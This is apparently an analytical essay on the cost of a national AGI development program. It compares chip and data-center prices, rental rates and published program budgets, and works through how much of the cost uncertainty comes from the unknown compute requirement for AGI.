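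Memory was the main reason for the increase. Bernstein expected the price of the fast memory next to each processor to rise from $16.6 to about $53 per gigabyte by 2027, and it attributed about $3.2 million of each rack's cost to memory and storage. By October it had revised its memory assumptions and cut its estimate for the rack to $7.52 million, as reported in 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). The estimate changed by 17 percent in four months, mostly because of one component, so it is not a very firm basis for a multiyear budget.

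Rubin is also about a fifth slower at 16-bit arithmetic than in the forum estimate, with Nvidia listing 2.88e17 FLOP/s per rack. At 8 bits, though, the same rack reaches 1.26e18 FLOP/s, more than four times its 16-bit speed rather than twice.

Comparing these prices with Berg and Ho's requires the cost of a rack including its share of the building, power and cooling. In June, Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt data center with 3,557 Rubin racks would cost $47.3 billion, or $13.3 million per rack. In October, it lowered its estimate for a one-gigawatt data center to $39.5 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the total cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. For Blackwell, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a Bernstein estimate of $5.9 million per rack.

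In every row of the table, training is assumed to last 100 days at 40 percent utilization. Each Blackwell GPU is assumed to perform 2.5e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 5e15 at 8-bit, and each gigawatt to power 3,557 Rubin racks.

| Hardware and source of price | Full cost per rack | Cost per 1e18 FLOP at 16 bits | Cost per 1e18 FLOP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and successors, Berg and Ho | not given | $12.4 | $6.2 |
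| Blackwell, Bernstein, 2025 | $5.9 million | $9.5 | $4.7 |
| Rubin, Bernstein, June 2026 | $13.3 million | $13.4 | $3.1 |
| Rubin, Bernstein, October 2026 | $11.1 million | $11.2 | $2.6 |
| Rubin, Huang, October 2026 | $14.1 million | $14.1 | $3.2 |

At 16 bits, a Rubin cluster costs about as much per FLOP as Berg and Ho assumed, and more than a Blackwell cluster. Rubin improves on Blackwell only in 8-bit arithmetic, where the price has fallen to about half of Berg and Ho's $6.2. If a government could train at 8 bits, the costs in the table would fall by about half, to roughly $3 billion for 1e27 FLOP and $3 trillion for 1e30.

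Nvidia also lists a 4-bit training mode that is twice as fast as 8-bit, which would further lower the rate to about $1.5 per 1e18 FLOP, though it is much less clear that a developer could train a frontier model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's reference design fits 40,000 GPUs into 100 megawatts, more than 1.5 times as many as Bernstein assumed for the same power. If Huang's $50 billion buys a gigawatt at that density, his price comes to about $2 per 1e18 FLOP at 8 bits.

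40 percent utilization gets harder to achieve as rated speeds go up, because a faster chip spends more time waiting for data. Nvidia projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. That reduction is slightly larger than the chips' 8-bit speeds alone would predict, so Nvidia evidently doesn't expect utilization to fall much. But this is a seller's projection for one hypothetical model.

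A project in Japan gives some idea of what the low end of the range would cost. Nvidia is working with a company called Noetra on a national computing facility for robotics and industrial AI, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs in 382 racks. Tom's Hardware estimates that the racks cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, based on quoted prices of $5 million to $7 million per rack. If the whole facility trained one model for 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, it would perform about 1.7e27 FLOP, which is above the low assumption for the compute AGI needs.

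The worked examples below keep the $6.2 rate only as an illustration. It is about twice the 2026 price of 8-bit training and half the price of 16-bit training, and all its inputs are public.

### Buying a cluster or renting one

The $6.2 rate is the price of buying a cluster, which the government still owns after the 100-day training run. If the cluster lasts six years, the period Bernstein used for depreciation, the run uses up less than 5 percent of the equipment's working life. If owners replace their chips every four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, the run uses up about 7 percent.

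In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt Blackwell data center costs $8.5 billion a year to own and operate, so 100 days cost about $2.3 billion, a small fraction of what the site costs to build. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Bernstein estimates that electricity for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion a year even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $7.9 billion of depreciation.

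A government that rented would pay only for the time it used. Denain and Wu price a training run this way:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilization × 3,600 seconds) × price of one chip for one hour.

In August 2026, an H100 rented for close to $3 an hour, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). With Berg and Ho's assumptions about utilization and precision, it performs about 2.8e18 FLOP an hour, so 1e18 FLOP costs about $1.05. A run of 1e27 FLOP would then cost about $1 billion instead of $6 billion.

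Buying one H100 costs $45,000 on Berg and Ho's first-year inputs, plus about $11,000 for its share of non-hardware costs. Renting one for 100 days at $3 an hour costs $7,200. At that rate, the rent for continuous use would reach the full $56,000 or so after a little over two years, so buying makes sense only for a government that has more than two years of work for the cluster or can find someone else to use it.

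Newer chips rent for more per hour but less per operation. A Blackwell B200 cost $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August, or about $0.8 per 1e18 FLOP. List prices for customers without a contract are higher. From October 1, the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. That is about $1.6 per 1e18 FLOP for the H100 and $1.2 for the B200.

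None of these prices was quoted for a national program. A run of 1e28 FLOP would occupy about 1.5 million H100s for 100 days, which is nearly as much computing as OpenAI was using for everything at the end of 2025. A program renting that much would be bidding against every AI company for the same chips. It would probably also have to sign a contract of several years before anyone would build the capacity, which would remove much of the advantage of renting.

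Renting also exposes the government to changes in the price of chip time, which rose in 2026. H100s rented for slightly under $2 an hour at the start of the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found every chip it tracked renting for 9 to 143 percent more than it would have if its value had declined steadily over six years. A government that already owned a cluster could have gained by renting out idle chips at good prices. But a glut of chips would push rents down again, and a government that had counted on that income would face a budget shortfall.

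### Adding research compute

The costs so far cover only the final training run. Based on Denain and Wu's figures for that run's share of the total, the whole research effort costs 4.4 times as much as the final run at MiniMax, 8.1 times at Z.ai and 10.4 times at OpenAI.

If a government rents its compute, the multiplier applies directly to the cost. At $1.05 per 1e18 FLOP, a final training run of 1e28 FLOP costs about $10.5 billion, and the research effort around it would cost between $46 billion and $109 billion.

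If a government buys its chips, the research multiplier doesn't raise the purchase price in the same way, because the experiments can run on the same chips before the final run starts. The government would need extra chips largely to finish sooner. At $6.2, the cluster for a 1e28 run costs $62 billion. If the final run takes 100 days, the experiments and the final run together take between about 440 and 1,040 days on that cluster. A government willing to wait three years could do all of it with the one cluster. To finish within a year, it would need between 1.2 and 2.9 clusters, which would cost $75 billion to $180 billion.

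The amount of research a program does also affects whether it should rent or buy. The purchase price is about six times the rent for one run, so renting is cheaper for a program that explores as little as MiniMax, and buying is cheaper for one that explores as much as Z.ai or OpenAI. This assumes that rents don't change and that the cluster lasts long enough to do the work.

A program that bought its chips over three years, as Berg and Ho's does, would have some compute for research before the final run. Suppose each year's chips start running at the end of that year, and the final run begins at the end of the third. By then, the first two years' chips could have done about three times as much computing as the final run will need. Total compute would then be about four times the final run's, which is close to MiniMax's ratio. To match OpenAI's ratio, the government would have to buy more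 chips or delay the final run by about 21 months.

OpenAI's budget offers a rough check on these numbers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If half of that goes to research and development, as in 2025, and a tenth of the research and development money goes to final training runs, as in 2024, OpenAI would spend about $2.5 billion on final runs. At $1.05 per 1e18 FLOP, that pays for about 2.4e27 FLOP. Both shares may well have changed, but the result is close to the earlier guesses about the size of the largest runs of 2026.

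Compute is not the only expense. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Some of the rest was the cost of serving customers. A government program might avoid that cost, but it would still have to pay its researchers.

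## What do published program proposals cost, and what compute do they assume?

Almost none of the published cost totals for an AGI program were calculated from a compute requirement. Most were based on the scale of something else, usually a famous past project or what the leading AI companies are building. The totals range from about $20 billion for a single cluster to well over $1 trillion.

### A share of national income

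Berg and Ho based their three-year total of $732 billion on NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo program, about 0.8 percent of US GDP. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. At $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, three years at that level would pay for a final run of about 6e28 FLOP, half the size of the final run in the Apollo-sized program.

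Berg and Ho asked how far a large program could push training compute. They don't claim that either amount would be enough for AGI, and they state that they are neither recommending nor predicting such a program.

The size of the program depends heavily on the precedent chosen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, lists several in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Between 1841 and 1850, British investors put a total of about 40 percent of GDP into railways, equivalent to about $11 trillion for the United States today. During the Second World War, the US government borrowed more than 60 percent of GDP, equivalent to over $17 trillion today. At the same cost per FLOP, those sums would buy about 1.8e30 and 2.7e30 FLOP. Estimates differ even for Apollo, the standard example. Aschenbrenner puts its peak at 0.4 percent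 of GDP, about half of Berg and Ho's figure, perhaps because theirs includes everything NASA did.

These precedents are decent evidence of how much a country will tolerate spending, but they are no evidence of how hard AGI is to build. If a government uses Apollo rather than the railways as its precedent, its budget will be about fifteen times smaller for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The size of a competitor's buildout

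The most detailed budget is for countries without a leading AI company. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a joint project for the EU, Canada and Australia would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote it in June, just after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, which also cut off US allies. He describes himself as a skeptic of such projects and says the essay can be read either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan would never work.

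| Item in Leicht's budget | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and member countries on board | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying out existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until the data centers open | 25 |
| Grid improvements and power plants | 10 |
| Energy | 3 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents for 18 months | 3 |
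| Total | 486–511 |

The second-largest item is spending unrelated to model training, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes": subsidized electricity for industry, money for regions that host data centers, and direct payments to people who lose out from AI. He expects the project's original motivation to fade long before the project delivers anything. He also notes that European governments spent far more on shielding their economies from Covid and the energy crisis.

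The staff budget allots $2.5 billion to about seven founders, $10 billion to 150 senior researchers, $40 billion to some 3,000 other staff, and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving American companies. Leicht offers these figures as orders of magnitude. At the $5 million to $8 million a year he quotes for senior researchers, 150 of them would cost $3 billion to $5 billion over four years, not $10 billion. The energy item looks too low. At Bernstein's estimate of $1.3 billion per gigawatt each year, electricity for Leicht's 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost about $7 billion a year once everything was running. Neither error matters much in a budget of $500 billion.

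Leicht bases his estimate of the chips needed on the computing capacity that one major American lab has already scheduled. His project would need less capacity for serving customers but perhaps more for research, and he assumes that American labs will add to their current plans. He arrives at a minimum of about 3 million Blackwell-class chips. He writes that his numbers "might be off by a lot", although he is reasonably confident of the order of magnitude.

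The project's assumed prices are plausible. Spending $275 billion to $300 billion on 3 million chips is $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the data center. Bernstein's 2025 figure of $5.9 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips is about $82,000 per chip. The project would therefore pay 12 to 22 percent more, which fits Leicht's expectation that newcomers pay a premium for construction expertise and for chips, which are already scarce.

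He doesn't convert the chips into FLOP. If each one performs 2.5e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and all of them train one model for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they perform about 2.6e28 FLOP. At 8-bit precision, they would perform about 5.2e28. Aschenbrenner's cruder rule, that a Blackwell chip is equivalent to roughly two H100s, gives 2.1e28 FLOP at 16 bits and 4.1e28 at 8 bits.

The project's first competitive model would be trained with less compute. Leicht hopes to deploy a frontier model within about two years of the launch, when perhaps half of the chips would have arrived. Half of the chips could perform at most 2.6e28 FLOP in 100 days, even at 8-bit precision.

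In *CERN for AI*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues had already used a similar method to estimate the cost of a European laboratory. They wanted it to be competitive with the leading private companies by 2026, which they judged would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Their estimate is €31.5 billion over three years: €13 billion for the chips; €5 billion for the connections between them; €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment; €4.5 billion for staff; €1.5 billion for energy; and €1 billion for other operations.

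Each superchip contains two Blackwell chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000 Blackwell chips. Under the assumptions above, a 100-day run on all of them would use 3.5e27 FLOP at 16 bits or 6.9e27 at 8 bits. Juijn and colleagues would spread the chips over as many as five campuses. A single campus with a fifth of the chips would reach 7e26 FLOP at 16 bits or 1.4e27 at 8 bits in the same time.

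The two budgets differ widely on pay. Both have about 3,000 ordinary staff, but Juijn and colleagues allow €500,000 per person a year, while Leicht's $40 billion works out to about $3.3 million per person a year. Leicht argues that a public project has no shares to offer, so it must pay in cash what American companies pay in stock. His estimate is also the later one, and he estimates senior pay from what Meta reportedly paid top researchers.

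But most of the gap between €31.5 billion and $500 billion comes from different assumptions about which competitors to keep up with and for how long. Juijn and colleagues assume that keeping up with the leading companies in 2026 takes 400,000 chips, while Leicht assumes that keeping up with one of them to the end of the decade takes 3 million. The International Center for Future Generations nevertheless repeated its range of €30 billion to €35 billion in a later paper, as the cost of the first three years. Juijn and colleagues found other European plans priced from €25 billion to €110 billion, and Science|Business reports that the research network CLAIRE and the association euRobotics requested €100 billion over six years.

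### Following the trend

A government can also assume that leading companies will keep increasing their spending at the historical rate, and aim to match what they would be spending when its program finishes. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) does this for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure but not enough to compete alone.

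One projection of training costs starts from the $480 million spent to train Grok 4, which includes hardware wear and electricity but not salaries, and rises 2.4-fold a year to $6.6 billion in 2028. Another projects the cost of the leading cluster, starting from $3 billion for the hardware that trained Grok 3 and rising 1.9-fold a year to $20.6 billion in 2028. Neither figure is an annual budget, and a leading company may undertake several such projects in a year.

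Grok 4's training cost about $0.96 per 1e18 FLOP, close to the recent rental price of an H100. At that rate, a $6.6 billion run would use about 7e27 FLOP, or 1.5e28 FLOP if chips got 1.3 times cheaper each year. The estimate based on the cluster's cost is lower. If buildings and power make up a fifth of the total, the cluster costs about $26 billion, which pays for about 4e27 FLOP at $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP.

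A $6.6 billion run and a $20.6 billion cluster don't fit together very well. The run would use up about a third of the cluster's value, which is more than a year of continuous training if the chips last four years. The more likely explanation is that the cluster figure is too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which supplied the annual growth factor of 1.9, puts the hardware of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025, more than twice the figure that Abecassis and colleagues started from. The same growth from $7 billion gives $48 billion in 2028. If the trend continues to June 2030, it reaches $200 billion, 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts.

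Companies have already passed the lower line. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. Even if hardware is only 68 percent of that, the hardware alone would cost about $24 billion, which is more than Abecassis and colleagues expected the world's leading cluster to cost two years from now.

Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, quoting Epoch AI's warning that the underlying method "lacks reliability or has significant limitations" and listing people who disagree with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, compared with their $1.15 billion. They also don't think bridge powers need to match American spending in the short term, since DeepSeek and Mistral got close to the frontier with much less. The $20.6 billion is therefore better read as an estimate of what competitors spend than as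 a program budget.

Aschenbrenner's trend is steeper. In his forecast, the largest cluster grows about tenfold every two years, from the equivalent of 10,000 H100s and $500 million for GPT-4 in 2022 to about a million H100s and tens of billions of dollars in 2026. By 2030 it has the equivalent of 100 million H100s, costs more than $1 trillion, and uses over a fifth of current US electricity production. In dollars, this forecast has held up better than the later, more cautious one, since Colossus 2's cost fits his figure for 2026. At $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, a trillion dollars would buy about 1.6e29 FLOP. Scaling up GPT-4's training compute in proportion to the size of his clusters gives about 2e29 FLOP.

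Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes deliberately exceeding the trend. A coalition led by the United States would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, because a big lead would give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought, a research organization, expects that the largest run would otherwise cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the project's own run would cost $3 trillion to $10 trillion and use roughly 5e29 to 1.6e30 FLOP. Members would pay in proportion to their shares, and the United States would hold 52 percent. Forethought concedes that even $1 trillion might be politically difficult, and recommends starting early, while the largest runs still cost less.

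### What governments have committed

Actual public spending is much smaller. In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The November 2025 executive order that created the mission calls the AI race "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*). If the United States spent the same share of GDP on the mission as it did on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would spend $5 billion in about fifteen days.

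If all of that money went into one cluster, it would pay for a run of about 8e26 FLOP at the $6.2 rate, which is more than Grok 4's training but less than the lowest common assumption for AGI. Most of it will be spent on other things. The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific problems such as pediatric cancer, materials and the power grid, and more than 15 agencies contribute grants, datasets and laboratories. The National Science Foundation is putting $380 million into 20 automated laboratories, and the Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027, according to GovConWire. The Department of Energy's share includes over $250 million for research awards, according to the American Institute of Physics.

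Companies and other partners have pledged another $800 million in money, computing credits, expertise and access to models, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 to set up several AI supercomputers at the Department of Energy, FedScoop reported. This is one of the larger sums explicitly meant for computing. Combined into one machine, the supercomputers could train a model with about 2e26 FLOP, half of what xAI used for Grok 3 in early 2025.

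The EU's plans include more hardware. Abecassis and colleagues value its commitments to AI computing at over €20 billion, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialized chips each by 2027. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and all 500,000 could work on one model, a 100-day run at 8-bit precision would use about 3.5e27 FLOP. But the EU has not reserved the chips for a single project, and splitting the run across five sites would be inefficient.

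Governments are paying for research and infrastructure that they would want anyway, which they can do without knowing how much compute AGI takes. So none of this is evidence that AGI is cheap or that governments believe it is.

### Who says what AGI needs

The table lists the largest final training run that each sum could pay for. The figures are illustrative. They are converted either from dollars, at $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, or from chip counts, assuming the chips run for 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

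| Plan | Total | What sets the scale | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | over $5 billion | agencies' research programs | 8e26 |
| Abecassis and colleagues | $20.6 billion for a 2028 cluster | trend in hardware cost | 4e27 |
| Juijn and colleagues | €31.5 billion | leading companies in 2026 | 7e27 |
| Leicht | $500 billion | one American lab's plans | 5e28 |
| Berg and Ho | $732 billion | Apollo's peak share of GDP | 1.2e29 |
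| Situational Awareness | over $1 trillion for a 2030 cluster | trend in cluster size | 1.6e29 |
| Forethought | $3 trillion to $10 trillion | three to ten times the largest rival run | 5e29 to 1.6e30 |

If AGI takes 1e27 FLOP, everything in the table except the Genesis funding would pay for it. At 1e28, the European laboratory is too small, but Leicht's project is more than big enough. At 1e29, Leicht's project is also too small, and at 1e30, only the upper end of Forethought's proposal is big enough. Whether a plan provides far more than needed or far too little therefore depends on how much compute AGI takes, and almost none of the plans includes an estimate of that.

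Aschenbrenner comes closest to estimating what AGI needs. He thinks it will probably take a cluster of about $100 billion "or less", with the trillion-dollar cluster as the fallback if AGI turns out to be harder than he expects. At the $6.2 rate, $100 billion buys about 1.6e28 FLOP, which is in the lower half of the range that forecasters give. But he gives the estimate in parentheses, in dollars rather than FLOP, and without a calculation. The trend line that takes up the rest of the chapter does not depend on it.

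Forethought's draft treaty would require member countries to get permission to train any model with more than 1e27 FLOP, and to show that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The project could later change this supervision threshold as algorithms improve. The threshold implies that Forethought considers automated research possible somewhere above 1e27 FLOP, but not that 1e27 is enough for AGI, which the note defines as doing essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

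The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from a Washington think tank, gives no figures for a program's cost or compute, but its central recommendation depends on an assumption about both. It recommends several AGI "moonshots" in parallel, on the grounds that AGI is not purely a matter of hardware and the country can therefore afford more than one. That is reasonable if each program needs a cluster for 1e27 FLOP, since four would cost about $25 billion, but absurd if each needs 1e30, since four would then cost about $25 trillion.

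Proposals have a good reason to leave out the compute needed for AGI: nobody knows what it is, and serious estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. A finance ministry can, however, look up roughly what the leading companies spend and test whether the program's models do as well as theirs. Because Leicht wants a project whose payoff skeptical policymakers and cautious treasuries can recognize, and only one method has so far produced frontier models, he proposes copying that method at full scale.

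For the countries Leicht has in mind, the compute requirement may not matter much. If AGI takes 1e28 FLOP, a coalition that keeps up with American companies reaches it at about the same time as they do. If it takes 1e32, the American companies don't have AGI either, and the coalition still has models as good as theirs. Leicht fears dependence on somebody else's AI, and parity removes that dependence in both cases.

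This defense is much weaker for the United States. Most of the leading companies are American, so a US program that only matched them would buy the government something it could get under contract. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a program to acquire AGI, and matching OpenAI would achieve that only if OpenAI is about to succeed. A US program therefore has to exceed the frontier. Forethought chose its multiples of three and ten to secure a lead over rivals, which is a sensible goal, but a tenfold lead would not be enough to reach AGI if AGI needs a hundred times the frontier's compute.

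The frontier is also harder to measure than the defense suggests. A government would be matching outsiders' estimates, which vary widely. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion, while Aschenbrenner projects hundreds of billions. By Aschenbrenner's account, the companies build because they expect revenue from AI products to pay for it, and much of what they build is for serving customers. They didn't derive their plans from a compute requirement for AGI, so slower growth in demand for chatbots and coding agents would have lowered the benchmark without making AGI any easier to train.

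Finally, matching the frontier requires spending with no end date. Leicht expects the first frontier model to help for "about three months" before the project has to compete commercially with the American companies. His $500 billion covers four years, but he expects the coalition to keep subsidizing the project for the foreseeable future.

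## Does the compute requirement matter more than every other cost input?

The compute requirement matters more than any other input to the cost of computing. In the worked example below, it accounts for about four-fifths of the uncertainty in that cost. It is less clear whether it matters most for a program's whole budget, because a government may have to pay for researchers, power lines and political support even if AGI needs little compute.

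### How uncertain are the other inputs?

The cost of a given number of FLOP depends on six other inputs. The table shows the factor by which that cost changes between a low and a high value of each input, both taken from the estimates already discussed.

| Input | Range | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price, at 16 bits | $9.5 to $14.1 per 1e18 FLOP | 1.5x |
| Utilization | 15% to 40% | 2.7x |
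| Numerical precision | 16-bit or 8-bit, on Rubin chips | 4.4x |
| Length of the final run | 100 days to 8 months | 2.4x |
| Hardware's share of up-front cost | 68% to 80% | 1.2x |
| Research compute | 1 to 10.4 times the cost of the final run | 10x |

All the hardware prices are for 16-bit arithmetic, which avoids counting the effect of precision twice. They include Berg and Ho's price and Bernstein's and Huang's figures for newer chips. The forum estimate of $1.8 would widen the range to a factor of 8, but it is based on much cheaper racks than Nvidia now sells.

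The low value for utilization is the bottom of Denain and Wu's range for ordinary training, and the high value is Berg and Ho's assumption. The factor for precision would be at most 2 on an H100.

The length of the training run affects the budget only if the government buys its chips. If it can train for eight months, as Dean assumed for one of AI 2027's models, it needs less than half as many chips as it would need to finish the same run in 100 days. A government that rents chips pays for the same number of chip-hours either way.

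Research compute has the widest range because it depends on how the program runs its experiments. The low value is for a government that runs them on its own cluster before the final training run, and the high value is for one that rents compute and does as much exploratory research as OpenAI did in 2024.

Planners can also narrow most of these ranges before they commit much money. They can ask suppliers for quotes, measure utilization on a small cluster, and choose how long the final run will last, but nobody can tell them how much compute AGI will require.

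### A distribution for the requirement

To compare the compute requirement with the other inputs, a planner has to estimate how likely each value is. Suppose, for illustration, that a government is 90 percent confident that the final training run will take between 1e27 and 1e30 FLOP, counting the operations that chips would actually perform using the algorithms available at the time. Suppose also that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning it forms a bell curve when plotted in orders of magnitude.

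The median is then 3.2e28 FLOP, because 28.5 is halfway between the exponents 27 and 30. A bell curve's 90 percent interval is about 3.29 standard deviations wide, so an interval of three orders of magnitude implies a standard deviation of 0.91 orders of magnitude. The requirement has a 42 percent chance of being between 1e28 and 1e29 FLOP, and a 29 percent chance each of being lower or higher. At $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, the median run costs just under $200 billion.

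Many forecasters would find the illustrative distribution too narrow. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a median requirement that would still be about 1.5e32 FLOP in 2030 if algorithms got three times as efficient every year. The illustrative distribution gives almost no chance to a requirement that high. It also leaves out the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with known methods.

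Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that training runs of around 2e29 FLOP are likely to be possible by 2030. About 19 percent of the illustrative distribution is above that figure. The dollar amounts below for those cases come from simply multiplying compute by its unit price, and a program might not be able to buy that much compute by 2030 even if it had the money.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the requirement?

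Because the inputs multiply, they are best compared by their proportional effects. Halving utilization doubles the cost of any run, but the dollars this adds depend on the run's size, from $6.2 billion at 1e27 FLOP to $6.2 trillion at 1e30 FLOP.

Logarithms remove this problem by turning multiplication into addition. A factor of 1,000 becomes 3, a factor of 10 becomes 1, and a factor of 3 becomes about 0.48. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too, so the uncertainty in the sum is easy to divide among them. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if every input follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, each input's share of the total variance depends on the square of its range.

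For the example, suppose that research compute is uncertain by a factor of 10, that each of the other five inputs is uncertain by a factor of 3, and that all the inputs are independent. These factors describe 90 percent intervals, like the one for the requirement.

| Input | 90% range | Orders of magnitude | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 1,000x | 3 | 9 | 81% |
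| Research compute | 10x | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Each of the five others | 3x | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2% |

The 90 percent interval for the other six inputs combined spans a factor of 29. Multiplying their separate ranges, five factors of 3 and one factor of 10, gives 2,430, which is more than the compute requirement's factor of 1,000. But that product compares a program where all six inputs turn out well with one where all six turn out badly. Independent inputs rarely line up like that, because good luck with one usually offsets bad luck with another. A government that knew the compute requirement exactly would still be uncertain about the cost by a factor of 29, compared with a factor of 1,000 if it knew everything else exactly.

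Factors of 3 are also high for some inputs. Using the factors from the first table instead raises the compute requirement's share slightly, to 83 percent. Adding the forum's hardware price lowers it to 78 percent.

The compute requirement's share of the variance depends much more on how wide its range is. Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* estimates the requirement with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, which would account for 98 percent of the variance. If a government could narrow the range to a single order of magnitude, say from 1e28 to 1e29 FLOP, the share would fall to about 32 percent, the same as for research compute. The requirement accounts for more of the variance than the other six inputs combined only if the top of its range is more than 29 times the bottom.

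A government might achieve some of that narrowing by deciding what it wants to build. For example, if a program's charter specified an automated programmer rather than "AGI", the range could shrink without any new knowledge about AI.

The comparison is uneven because it splits the cost of computing into six inputs but treats the compute requirement as one, although the requirement combines several assumptions, including the definition of AGI and the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year rather than threefold, the difference compounds to a factor of 256 between 2022 and 2030. If two independent assumptions contributed equally to the requirement's variance, each would account for about 40 percent of the total variance. Either would still outweigh research compute by more than four to one, but no single assumption would then outweigh all the others.

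### If the inputs are not independent

A very large program would probably pay more per chip, since it would be competing with everyone else for a limited supply. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* deliberately measures investment in real quantities of chips and workers, which leaves out the price increases that are likely when "demand far outstrips supply". A budget has to include those increases. If the price per FLOP doubled each time the size of the run increased tenfold, the thousandfold range in compute would become an eight-thousandfold range in cost, and the compute requirement's share of the variance would rise to 88 percent.

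Governments might also economize more on large runs. A program that needed 1e30 FLOP would have a strong reason to train for longer and to put more effort into making 8-bit arithmetic work. If these measures could cut its costs by a factor of 3, and a program that needed 1e27 FLOP didn't use them, the requirement's share would fall to about 75 percent. So moderate correlations can push the result in either direction, but neither example reverses it.

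Measuring cost in dollars makes more of a difference. In the original example, the compute requirement by itself explains about 35 percent of the variance in dollar cost, and the other six inputs by themselves explain less than 1 percent. The remaining 64 percent comes from interactions among the inputs. Poor utilization adds a manageable amount to the cost of a $6 billion run, but on a $6 trillion run it adds more than most governments spend in a year. The other inputs therefore matter, but mainly when the requirement is already high.

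### Costs that are added rather than multiplied

A more serious objection is that a national program has costs besides computing, which don't necessarily change with the number of FLOP. Leicht's budget includes about $186 billion for these costs, mostly for staff and for keeping the support of voters and member countries.

Suppose a program has to pay this $186 billion whatever the compute requirement turns out to be. At $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, the compute costs between $6.2 billion and $6.2 trillion. The whole program then costs between about $190 billion and $6.4 trillion, so a thousandfold range in compute cost becomes a 33-fold range in total cost.

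Nearly all of the change is at the low end. If AGI takes 1e27 FLOP, 97 percent of the budget goes to things other than compute, and doubling the requirement adds only 3 percent to the total. Compute takes more than half of the budget only above 3e28 FLOP, almost exactly the median of the illustrative distribution. So if Leicht's non-compute costs are fixed, there is about an even chance that they exceed the cost of compute.

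The fixed costs also reduce the proportional effect of hardware prices, utilization and the other compute inputs. With the compute requirement at its median, those six inputs together vary the cost of compute from about $36 billion to $1.06 trillion. Adding the $186 billion in fixed costs gives a total of $222 billion to $1.24 trillion, a factor of less than 6, compared with the requirement's factor of 33.

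If the compute requirement is low, though, the budget depends heavily on whether the government has to pay the fixed costs. A program that needs 1e27 FLOP costs about $192 billion with them and $6 billion without.

A small program could probably avoid many of these costs. Leicht allots $80 billion to political payments because the public in the EU, Canada and Australia would have to support a $500 billion project that takes years to show results. A government that wanted to buy a $6 billion cluster would face much less opposition. It would also need to spend less on the grid. Leicht's data centers draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, whereas the planned facility in Japan, which could perform more than 1e27 FLOP in 100 days, would draw roughly a tenth of a gigawatt.

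Juijn and colleagues' plan puts staff, energy and other operations at €7 billion over three years, which gives some idea of the fixed costs of a more modest program. If a government's fixed costs were $10 billion, its total cost would range from about $16 billion to $6.2 trillion, a factor of nearly 400. The compute requirement would then dominate the budget almost as much as it dominates the cost of computing.

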